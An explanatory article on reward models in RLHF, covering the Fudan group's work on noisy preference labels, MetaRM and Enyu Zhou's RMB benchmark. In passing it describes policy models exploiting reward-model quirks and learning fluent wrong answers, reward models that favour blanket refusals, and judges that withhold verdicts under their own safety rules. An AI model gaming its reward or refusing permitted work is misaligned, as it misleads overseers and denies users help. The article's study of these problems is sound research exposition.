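# Enyu Zhou on how well reward models capture helpfulness and harmlessness

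## Reward models and the Fudan group's January 2024 report on training them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to a prompt as a substitute for human judgement. Chatbot developers use reward models because training takes far more judgements than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so flaws in the scores limit how well the chatbot behaves. Developers usually want the scores to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes conflict.

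Enyu Zhou (周恩宇) studies how well reward models capture helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou is a doctoral student in computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai, supervised by Xuanjing Huang. Zhou's interests include reasoning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers and users intend. Zhou was first author, with Zheng and colleagues, of *RMB* (2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models. Zhou earlier co-wrote a long technical report on training reward models with 26 others.

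### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples (supervised fine-tuning). That model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The two answers form a preference pair, with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The best-known public collection is HH-RLHF, some 170,000 pairs from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes it.

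The next step turns the pairs into a reward model. Developers take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. (This makes it a discriminative reward model; a generative one states its verdict in text.) The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$:

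$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training strongly pushes the two scores in the other direction. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so a score of 5 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

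In the last step the reward model trains the policy model, which is the language model that developers want to align. The policy model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

$$r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

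where the KL divergence measures how far the policy model's answers have drifted from those of the supervised model it started as, and $\eta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers. It also keeps the policy model close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The policy model writes N answers, the reward model ranks them, and the user sees the top one. This avoids an unstable training run because the policy model doesn't change, but each reply takes N times as much computation to generate. Bai and colleagues, who call the method rejection sampling, mostly used 16 answers. They raised crowdworkers' pay because the replies were so slow.

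The reward model's mistakes pass into the policy model's answers. The policy model earns the same reward for a good answer as for a bad one that the reward model wrongly scores as good, so training moves it towards both. In an example from Bai and colleagues, one reply to a question about how American presidential elections work admits to not knowing, and another gives a fluent account with wrong numbers of electors. Their reward models strongly preferred the fluent one. A policy model trained on many such judgements would learn to give fluent wrong answers rather than admit that it doesn't know.

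The Fudan group also measured how policy models' exploitation of a reward model grows during training. They split their preference pairs in half, trained one reward model on each half, trained policy models against the first and scored the results with the second. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores exceeded the second's, a sign that the policy models were exploiting quirks of the reward model they were trained against. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The test could well understate the problem, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data may share errors.

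### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues did not define helpfulness or harmlessness and let their crowdworkers use their own judgement. In practice, a helpful answer does what the user asked, honestly and in full. A harmless answer avoids toxic language and does not help with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery. The two qualities can conflict. In an example from *Safe RLHF* (2023), a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the more complete and better-organised answer is both more helpful and more harmful. Annotators on that project ranked the two qualities separately.

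A reward model that learns only helpfulness or only harmlessness does badly on the other. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on only the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and tested them on pairs from XSTest, a set of prompts that mixes dangerous requests with innocent ones that sound dangerous. The models scored the refusal higher 98.7% of the time when refusing was right, but scored the answer higher only 5.8% of the time when answering was right.

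The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies, so the pairs show what to avoid but contain few examples of a good reply to a bad request. A reply like "I can't answer that" is therefore enough to score well. Bai and colleagues report that some early policy models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

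Training a reward model on helpfulness and harmlessness data together helps, though researchers disagree about how much. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on the mixture learned both, and that larger models did so better. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models and found that the mixed ones often did worse than those trained on one kind of data. They used small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, so both results may fit a single trend in which mixed training works better in larger models.

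### Ten reward models vote on the data

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses a more basic problem, which is that many of the human labels look wrong. Zhou is the ninth of its 27 authors, most of whom are at Fudan. The report starts from the known disagreement among people who label such data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs, and labellers at OpenAI agreed with one another on about 73%.

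To find the doubtful pairs, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data, shuffled into a different order each time. For each pair $i$ they took the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores and averaged it over the ten models:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r_m(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]$$

They call this average the preference strength. It was 9.16 for a pair in which a user asks for a singer's home address and the chosen answer refuses. It was 0.0027 for a pair with two nearly identical follow-up questions about a running routine. A pair about how to study for a test had a strength of −5.86, meaning that the ten models, on average, scored the answer the crowdworker had rejected well above the chosen one.

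About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning the ten models favoured the response the human label had rejected, even though they had been trained towards the label on those same pairs. These labels are not necessarily mistakes. Models trained on the same data all learn its majority preferences, so a reasonable minority taste would look the same as an error. Estimates also vary with the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%.

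As an outside check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, label the held-out validation pairs, which they sorted by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of pairs in the strongest group, 54.4% in a group with strength near zero, and only 16.4% in the weakest. These results support the voting, but GPT-4 is also a language model and may share preferences with the reward models that the crowdworkers did not have.

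The Fudan group then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data, ranked by strength. Models trained on the weakest two tenths scored below 50% accuracy on the validation set, worse than chance, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The other six tenths produced good models, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best one, because its pairs were so easy that a model could separate them by surface patterns.

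### Flipping, smoothing and margins

The most direct remedy is to swap the labels on the suspect pairs. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the two weakest tenths and retrained, accuracy on the validation set rose well above its earlier level. This result is largely expected because the Bradley-Terry loss is symmetrical. If a set of labels trains a model to 40% accuracy, the reversed labels should train one to about 60%. Training on those pairs together with all the others is a better test of whether flipping helps.

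Label smoothing is gentler. Instead of treating the human label as certain, it gives the opposite label a small weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LS}} = -\big[(1-\alpha)\log p + \alpha \log(1-p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the chosen answer. Widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the ordinary loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, a gap of about 2.2 points, and rises if the gap widens further. A wrong label therefore does less damage. Smoothing also helped on the strongest tenth of the data, where it stopped the loss from collapsing to zero before the model had learned anything general.

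The third device, the adaptive margin, asks for a wider gap on pairs where the preference is strong. Wang and colleagues credit the idea to Meta's report on its Llama 2 models. The formula as they print it (their Equation 6) has a slip:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) - \hat{\mu}(x,y)\big]$$

The margin $\hat{\mu}$ stands outside the sigmoid $\sigma$. It is a fixed number, calculated before training starts, so in that position it adds a constant to the loss and has no effect on what the model learns. To do its work it has to go inside:

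$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \hat{\mu}(x,y)\big)\big]$$

In this second form, training keeps widening the score gap for a pair with a strength of 9 until the gap passes 9, while a pair with a strength near zero needs almost no extra gap. The experiments presumably used this form, since the runs with a margin gave different results from those without.

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with four other methods: flipping, the margin alone, flipping with the margin, and smoothing with the margin. They used three validation sets, one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. Models trained the ordinary way or with the margin alone did best on the original labels but fluctuated on the other two sets, which suggests that they had learned the noise. The three methods that corrected labels gave stable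 results on all three sets.

The same split appeared when the group used the reward models to train policy models. The group switched off the KL penalty for these runs to expose the reward models' own behaviour. With reward models trained the ordinary way or with the margin alone, the policy model moved abruptly away from its starting point late in the run, while with the other three it drifted steadily.

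GPT-4 then judged the finished policy models' answers. All four recipes clearly beat the ordinary reward model on prompts written to provoke harmful replies, but the gain on helpfulness was smaller. Wang and colleagues suggest that the noise may be mostly in the harmlessness data, and that the two aims may also conflict during learning. They left the question of a conflict for later work, and RMB returned to it. Tanwar and Atanasova have since found some support for such a conflict. In their small models, nearly half of the neurons associated with helpfulness or harmlessness were associated with both. Copying the activity of those shared neurons from a helpfulness-only model into a mixed model moved the mixed model's judgements in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness-only model moved them in the opposite direction.

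Later tests of flipping labels had mixed results. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model scored negatively, which raised the policy model's win rate against the supervised model from 51.0% to 55.7%. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including a version of the Fudan vote with eight models. Their policy model's average score from an independent reward model was 6.00 with HH-RLHF unchanged, 6.33 with the suspect pairs removed, and 5.25 with those pairs flipped. Their explanation is that many suspect pairs have no right label, because the prompt is vague or both answers are harmful.

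Another of their results suggests that the weakness may instead lie in using models trained on noisy data to find that data's errors. When six publicly available reward models, trained elsewhere, picked the suspect pairs by majority vote, flipping the labels raised the score to 7.01 and removing the pairs raised it to 7.29. The final score also comes from a reward model, though, which could favour data that other reward models picked. Both of these studies used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy model on the pairs without a separate reward model, so neither repeats the Fudan experiment exactly. But they support a condition that Wang and colleagues stated themselves, that flipping and smoothing work if one can identify the bad labels accurately.

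### MetaRM and the moving target

Even with clean labels, a reward model becomes less useful as the policy model changes during training. The labeled pairs come from an early version of the policy model, which later writes differently. The reward model was not trained on these later answers and starts giving them all nearly the same score, which gives the policy model little guidance on how to improve. Collecting new human labels at every stage would solve this but would be expensive.

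The Fudan group's alternative is MetaRM. It appears in the January 2024 report and also in a separate conference paper with Zhou as third author, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. Each training update has four steps:

1. The current policy model writes several answers to the same prompt (five in the experiments), and the reward model scores them. A quantity $J$ measures how far apart the scores are.
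2. A trial update moves the reward model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla J$, which spreads those scores out.
3. The trial parameters $\theta'$ are used to compute the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the original human-labelled pairs.
4. The gradient of that loss at $\theta'$ updates the original parameters $\theta$, and the trial parameters are thrown away.

To a first approximation, the loss at $\theta'$ is the ordinary loss plus $\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla J$. The extra term is lowest where a step that fits the human labels better also spreads out the new answers' scores. Dou and colleagues describe this as learning more from the pairs that help with new text. But $J$ increases with any spread, whether or not the order is right. Nobody has labelled the new answers, so whether the reward model ranks them correctly depends on how well what it learned from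 the old labels generalizes.

In each round, the group adapted the reward model to the latest policy model and then trained the policy model again. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the resulting model was preferred to the supervised starting model, first by GPT-4 and then by people.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44 / 48 | 65 / 63 | 69 / 72 | 64 / 68 | – |
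| Helpfulness | 39 / 44 | 62 / 65 | 73 / 69 | 67 / 65 | – |
| Summarising posts | 51 / 54 | 55 / 57 | 67 / 63 | 78 / 77 | 72 / 69 |

Dialogue performance peaks in round three and declines in round four, while summarising peaks a round later. With 100 prompts per comparison, a five-point drop in any one row could be chance. But all six series fall in their last round, and in the fourth round of dialogue training the reward kept rising while the fluency of the text became erratic. The policy model had probably begun to exploit the reward model again. Dou, Liu and colleagues conceded in *MetaRM* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, that they still needed GPT-4 or human judges to decide when to stop training.

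In GPT-4 evaluations against ordinary PPO, the best MetaRM round won 54% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 15%. On helpfulness, it won 65% and lost 5%. On prompts from other datasets, for which the reward model had no human labels, its lead over PPO shrank to 40% wins against 26% losses on harmlessness and 39% against 18% on helpfulness.

The experiments on labels and on MetaRM all used one base model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the group used GPT-4 for much of the judging. In the group's check, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues call their evaluation incomplete and not fully rigorous, and they collected no new preference data.

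In 2026, Junyi Zhou, Zhang and colleagues described a shift towards reward models that evaluate answers against a written rubric, which is meant to make them less sensitive to surface features. HH-RLHF is still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova counted more than 28,000 downloads a month in 2026.

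## RMB in October 2024, how it was built and which weaknesses it found

RMB, short for reward model benchmark, compares a reward model's preferences with a fixed set of labels, so developers can test the reward model without first training a chatbot. Zhou, Guodong Zheng and Binghai Wang contributed equally to the paper, which has 14 authors, most of them at Fudan. When the group began, the only comparable test was RewardBench, which reuses existing preference pairs in four broad categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Zhou and colleagues argue that four categories are too few, because what people want depends on the situation. For example, a summary should be short, but a story need not be. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while a message about self-harm also calls for compassion.

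### From chat logs to labelled pairs

The prompts come mainly from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The group sorted them into 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. The helpfulness scenarios cover 12 tasks, such as coding, translation and role play. Eleven of the harmlessness scenarios each cover one kind of harm, such as violent crime or breaches of privacy, and the twelfth covers prompts that involve several kinds. Language models proposed a category for each prompt, and at least one person checked it.

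The group filtered the prompts both before and after sorting them. They kept English conversations of fewer than five turns and dropped near-duplicates. They then removed easy prompts, meaning helpfulness prompts that Vicuna-7B, a weak chatbot, could already answer well and harmful prompts that an early Mistral chatbot answered safely. The remaining harmful prompts had therefore each got past at least one chatbot's safety training.

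Fourteen language models, from the top to the bottom of the public rankings, then wrote the answers. GPT-4-turbo first read a general description of helpfulness or harmlessness and listed up to five key features that a good answer to the particular prompt should have. It then scored each answer from 1 (none of the features) to 5 (all of them), with half points allowed. Two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair if their scores differ, but by less than 2.5 points, because a wider gap would make the choice too easy.

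The scoring sometimes ranks a refusal below another answer to a risky prompt. In one pair, a user asks how to disguise a murder as a natural death. GPT-4o mini replies only that it can't assist, and this beats a list of instructions from Vicuna. In another, a user asks how to find an ex-partner's new address and phone number. GPT-4o mini gives the same one-line refusal but loses to a long answer from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which warns about privacy and consent, suggests a lawyer if there are shared children or a legal dispute, and recommends support for a user who is struggling to move on. Zhou and colleagues intended the answer with more guidance to win when two answers are equally harmless. These two are arguably not equally harmless, since Gemini's answer also mentions public records and private investigators, which a stalker could use.

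Sources give different sizes for the benchmark. The paper's main text gives 3,197 prompts and over 18,000 pairs, and the conference slides from Fudan NLP Lab also give over 18,000 pairs. The appendix tables add up to 3,155 prompts and 17,131 pairs, of which 10,067 test helpfulness and 7,064 harmlessness. They also include 3,786 Best-of-N lists. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) counts 25,845 test items, more than the pairs and lists combined.

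### How far people agree with the labels

Zhou and colleagues had three students judge a random sample of pairs without knowing GPT-4-turbo's scores. GPT-4-turbo's labels matched the students' choices on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. The figures for RewardBench's labels were 74.8% and 89.1%. They attribute the difference on harmlessness to RewardBench's simpler question, which is only whether the model refused.

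The students agreed with one another on 70% of helpfulness pairs and 86% of harmlessness pairs, so GPT-4-turbo was about as good as another student at predicting a student's view of helpfulness, but worse on harmlessness. The students' agreement with GPT-4-turbo may also be somewhat inflated, because they worked partly from the same list as the model. Before judging, they picked the five features they thought most important from GPT-4-turbo's key features and five more from Claude 3 Opus.

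A further check shows the effect of listing the features first. It used only the paper's "golden set", the comparisons on which all three annotators agreed.

| Scoring method | Helpfulness agreement | Harmlessness agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, two stages | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo, one stage | 76.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus, two stages | 85.4% | 87.1% |

Listing the features first raises agreement by about 9 points on helpfulness and 12 on harmlessness. The choice of judge matters little for helpfulness, but on harmlessness, agreement with people was about 10 points lower for Claude 3 Opus than for GPT-4-turbo, so the last row only partly supports Zhou and colleagues' inference that the choice matters little. All these agreement figures are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because the golden set leaves out cases that people dispute.

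### Scoring a reward model

RMB gives each reward model two scores. Let $g(a,b)$ equal 1 if the reward model prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and 0 otherwise. A discriminative reward model prefers the answer it scores higher, and a generative one names its choice after a short comparison. Over $N$ preference pairs,

$$\text{Pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(x_i^{\text{chosen}},\, x_i^{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

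The other score uses lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, all of which GPT-4-turbo scored below the winner. With $M$ lists and $P_i$ losers in list $i$,

$$\text{Best-of-N accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} g\big(x_i^{\text{winner}},\, x_{ij}^{\text{loser}}\big)$$

Because the formula multiplies the comparisons together, one mistake makes the whole list count as zero. In an example from the paper, a user gives a bowl's height, volume and top diameter and asks for its bottom diameter. The winning answer is 4.9 cm and the losing answers are 9.9 cm and 8.4 cm. If a reward model scores them 1.8, 0.4 and 2.1 respectively, it puts the winner above the first loser but below the second. It gets 50% if the two pairs are counted separately, but $1 \times 0 = 0$ if they are counted as a list.

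The winning answer in this example is also wrong. It sets up the correct equation but solves it incorrectly, since the true diameter is about 4.4 cm. The label means only that it is the best of the three answers. A high score on RMB therefore shows that a reward model can pick the better answer, but doesn't show that it can recognise a correct one.

### The 2024 leaderboard

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, 11 generative and eight discriminative. Five of them show the range of results. The overall score is the plain average of the other four columns, and all figures are percentages.

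| Reward model | Type | Helpfulness, Best-of-N | Helpfulness, pairwise | Harmlessness, Best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairwise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | generative | 63.9 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 81.4 | 73.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | discriminative | 60.4 | 77.4 | 67.4 | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | generative | 70.5 | 83.8 | 51.8 | 76.4 | 70.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | discriminative | 67.9 | 81.8 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 68.3 |
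| Gemini 1.5 Pro | generative | 53.6 | 76.3 | 29.9 | 66.1 | 56.5 |

GPT-4o came first overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on helpfulness. Llama 2 70B had the lowest overall score, 43.8%. Every model did worse on lists than on pairs, except two whose harmlessness scores look like a copying error.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the top places that generative models show great promise as reward models. They suggest that a generative model can follow written criteria and weigh pros and cons before deciding, as a person does, whereas a discriminative model must do this implicitly in a single pass. The leaderboard supports a weaker version of the claim, because four of the five lowest places also went to generative models, and Eurus, with only 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on helpfulness. General ability seems to matter more than whether a model is generative or discriminative. Among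 the generative models, RMB scores correlated at 0.64 with places on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

The copying error affects two generative judges from Skywork. Their pairwise harmlessness scores on the leaderboard, 61.4% and 57.8%, are the same as their Best-of-N scores, but in the paper's breakdown by type of harm, the two models average about 84% and 81% on pairs. Both should probably rank higher.

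### Steady on helpfulness, uneven on harm

The best reward models performed about equally well across the helpfulness tasks. In pairwise comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 82.0% (role play) and 86.3% (code), and GPT-4o between 77.5% (rewriting) and 86.2% (code). Weaker models varied more; for example, one of Skywork's discriminative models scored 86.9% on code but 71.1% on chat.

The paper's evidence for this finding is mostly Best-of-N scores, which look faulty. For all 19 models, the score on code matches the overall helpfulness score to three decimal places. The classification task has only 31 lists, so chance alone should make a model's score there differ from its overall score by 8 or 9 points, but no model's score differs by more than 2. Some lists probably entered the averages for several tasks. The reported rank correlations between tasks, many of them 0.99 or 1.00, are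 therefore too high to trust. The pairwise scores do not have this problem, and they support a weaker version of the same conclusion.

Results on harmlessness varied much more by subject. The table gives pairwise accuracy for four of the 12 scenarios. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Non-violent crime | Specialised advice | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.3 | 89.5 | 85.6 | 80.7 |
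| Starling-RM-34B | 92.2 | 88.1 | 80.4 | 75.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 71.7 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 84.5 | 89.3 | 72.2 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.1 | 85.0 | 74.1 | 50.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 83.3 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 86.6 |

Sexual content, which here means requests for erotica, is the clearest case and the largest harm scenario, with 177 of the 1,021 harmful prompts. Eurus was right on nearly nine in ten pairs about medical, legal or financial advice but scored slightly below chance on erotica, as did four other models. Skywork's larger judge, by contrast, did better on erotica than on non-violent crime. Across all the models, rankings on sexual content correlated at 0.91 with rankings on sex-related crimes but only 0.28 with rankings on specialised advice. A developer who tests a reward model on one kind of harm therefore learns little about how it will handle another.

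Some generative judges also sometimes gave a neutral verdict when comparing two answers to a harmful prompt, because of their own safety rules. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often this happened or which models did it, but they argue that a good model should be able to tell an evaluation from a real attack. Neutral verdicts could explain some odd results, since a single one fails the whole list. On sexual content, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 71.7% of pairs right but only 25.3% of lists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 11.5% of lists, far below the one in three that random scores would achieve on a list with two losers. If neutral verdicts are the cause, these scores reflect how willing a judge was to choose an answer as well as how well it could judge.

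### The wording of the instructions

A generative reward model's score also depends on the wording of its instructions. The standard instructions asked the model to judge helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues tried a longer version that also named relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Best-of-N accuracy on helpfulness fell for five of the six models, by 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 8.1 for Llama 2 70B, and rose by 0.3 for the sixth. They suggest that the extra criteria made the task harder, or that no single standard of helpfulness fits every prompt.

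Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36.5% to 46.9%. The other five models' scores rose or fell by less than 2 points. The standard instructions already called for a short explanation before the verdict, so the experiment tested the effect of an additional instruction to reason, not the effect of reasoning itself.

### Is there a trade-off between the two goals?

Zhou and colleagues state that it is hard for a reward model to be good at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness. Starling did well on harmlessness and only moderately on helpfulness, and Eurus the reverse. As statistical evidence they rank ten leading models on each goal and compute the Spearman correlation,

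$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 260, which gives about −0.57: models with a high rank on one goal tended to have a low rank on the other.

This correlation is not significant at the usual 5% level, which with ten models requires an absolute value of about 0.65. The ten models are also not quite the top ten, since they include Skywork's smaller judge, which ranked 13th overall, and omit a Skywork discriminative model that ranked sixth. Correcting this error strengthens the correlation to −0.67 on the same Best-of-N scores, so the error did not create the pattern.

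Choosing the models by their overall score is a more serious problem. A model that is mediocre on helpfulness can reach the top ten only if it is very good on harmlessness, and vice versa. Among the top ten, the two scores will therefore tend to move in opposite directions, even if they are unrelated across models in general. The same effect occurs at colleges that admit students for either grades or sporting talent, where the best athletes tend to have lower grades.

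Over all 19 models the sign reverses. Averaging the two scores for each goal and ranking every model gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 379}{19 \times 360} \approx +0.67$$

The correlation is +0.55 for the Best-of-N scores alone, and replacing the two miscopied Skywork scores with averages from the breakdown by harm lowers the +0.67 to a little over 0.5. By any of these figures, reward models that judged helpfulness well usually judged harmlessness well too.

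This does not rule out a trade-off. The 19 models differ greatly in general ability, and a strong model will beat a weak one on both goals whether or not the goals conflict. RMB's harmlessness labels also reward helpful guidance, so the two scores are not independent. Finding a trade-off requires comparing models of equal ability that differ only in their training.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested their small reward models on XSTest. The models trained only on harmlessness preferred refusals for nearly every prompt. Those trained only on helpfulness were right on 91.4% of the prompts that deserved an answer but only 11.5% of those that deserved a refusal. Models trained on both kinds of data were far better balanced, at 63.9% and 86.1%, but scored 27 points lower than the helpfulness-only models on the innocent prompts and 13 points lower than the harmlessness-only models on the dangerous ones.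 On the harder everyday questions from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, mixed training barely reduced accuracy (94.2% against 95.6%). The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness seems to lie mainly in deciding when to refuse.

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. The first is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some prompts, which would limit any reward model. The second is that reward models learn superficial features. Helpfulness data favours long, detailed answers and harmlessness data favours refusals, so a model that has learned to prefer one style will misjudge cases that call for the other. Better training data could fix this second problem.

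Later results suggest room to improve on both goals. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) still find that some reward models do well on one goal and noticeably worse on the other, but their own model scored 65.7% on helpfulness lists and 61.2% on harmlessness lists. They also give an overall RMB score of 81.2% for a newer Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, against 73.8% for GPT-4o, the leader in 2024.

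## The argument for Best-of-N testing over pairwise testing

Zhou and colleagues designed RMB to improve on RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2024. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 preference pairs in four categories.

| Category | Pairs | What a good reward model prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | a thorough, correct reply to a weaker one |
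| Chat hard | 456 | a reply that follows the instruction to a polished one that misses it |
| Safety | 740 | a refusal if the request is dangerous, an answer if it only sounds dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct mathematics or code to a version with an error |

Most labels have a reason anyone can check, such as a bug or a false statement, so a good reward model should get nearly all of them right. A fifth group, made up of older test sets, counts at half weight.

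Zhou and colleagues criticise RewardBench for its broad categories, its partly synthetic prompts, its purely pairwise format, and its safety labels, which only separate refusals from other answers. The objection to the safety labels is partly unfair, because the answer is labelled better than the refusal in 250 of the 740 safety pairs, so a reward model that always prefers refusals does badly. But RewardBench doesn't compare two harmless answers of different quality, as RMB does.

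RewardBench and RMB can lead a developer to choose different reward models. ArmoRM, a discriminative model with 8 billion parameters, led the open models on RewardBench with 89.0%, ahead of Eurus (81.6%) and Starling (81.4%). On RMB the order is reversed, with Starling at 71.2%, Eurus at 68.3% and ArmoRM at 64.6%. It was an open question which ranking better predicts the quality of the resulting chatbot, and Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), listed it as future work.

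### Rewarding the best answer

Zhou and colleagues argue for the list format roughly as follows:

1. A reward model's job in alignment is to reward high-quality answers.
2. Pairwise accuracy measures whether it can pick the better of two answers, which is only indirectly related to that job.
3. Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to pick one answer from several, and a list test measures this directly.
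4. A list test should therefore predict alignment better than a pairwise test.

The contrast in the second step is weaker than it looks. A discriminative model's result on a list depends only on how its scores compare two at a time, so the list format only changes how mistakes are counted. Suppose two reward models each judge ten lists, each with two losers, and make four mistakes in the 20 comparisons, for a pairwise accuracy of 80%. If one model's mistakes fall in two lists and the other's in four, their Best-of-N accuracies are 80% and 60%. The second model would also give users a worse answer twice as often, which pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect.

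The first step of the argument applies better to Best-of-N sampling than to reinforcement learning. PPO uses every answer's score, so the order of mediocre answers and the size of the gaps between scores also matter. Neither of RMB's tests measures those gaps. Best-of-N accuracy also penalises a reward model as much for choosing the second-best answer as for choosing the worst.

RMB's lists also differ from real Best-of-N sampling. A winner only has to beat the losers in its own list, so a list can leave out a better answer to the same prompt. Each list has two to five losers, and the answers come from different language models. The list format still caught on, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses lists of one winner and three losers.

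### How much harder the lists are

Scores on lists were on average 17.5 points lower than on pairs, and they varied more. Their standard deviation was 12.1 points, against 7.6 for pairs, on helpfulness, and 13.2 against 6.9 on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the list test is harder and separates reward models better.

Most of the drop from pairwise scores to list scores comes from having to get more comparisons right. If a reward model gets a share $p$ of pairs right and its mistakes are independent, it gets both comparisons right in a list with two losers with probability $p^2$. For GPT-4o on helpfulness, $0.815^2 = 0.664$, and its actual list score was 63.9%. Across all 19 models, the squares of the pairwise helpfulness scores average 56.8%, and the actual list scores average 56.9%.

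Squaring also spreads scores out. Models that score 80% and 70% on pairs are 10 points apart, but their squares, 64% and 49%, are 15 points apart. The standard deviation of helpfulness scores is 7.6 points on pairs and 12.1 on lists. Squaring the pairwise scores raises it to 10.8, which accounts for about 70% of the increase. On harmlessness, squaring accounts for less than half of the increase. Much of the rest comes from a few generative judges with very low list scores, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got 29.9%, while its squared pairwise score is 43.7%.

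A wider spread is useful only if random error grows more slowly. RMB has 10,067 helpfulness pairs but only 2,109 helpfulness lists. The usual sampling formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for a typical pairwise score and 1.1 for a typical list score, so the error grows more than the spread. But the formula understates the pairwise error, because several pairs share each prompt and are not independent. It is still unclear which test separates reward models more reliably.

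Moving from pairs to lists lowered the accuracy of generative judges by 19.1 points on helpfulness and 22.2 on harmlessness, compared with 16.7 and 15.8 for discriminative models. The format probably explains part of this difference. A discriminative model uses the same score for the winner in every comparison, so if that score is too low, several of its mistakes can fall in the same list. A generative judge decides each comparison separately. With two losers, random scores put the winner on top one time in three, while a separate coin toss for each comparison does so only one time in four. All eight discriminative models scored above the square of their pairwise accuracy on both goals, while seven of the 11 generative judges scored below it on helpfulness.

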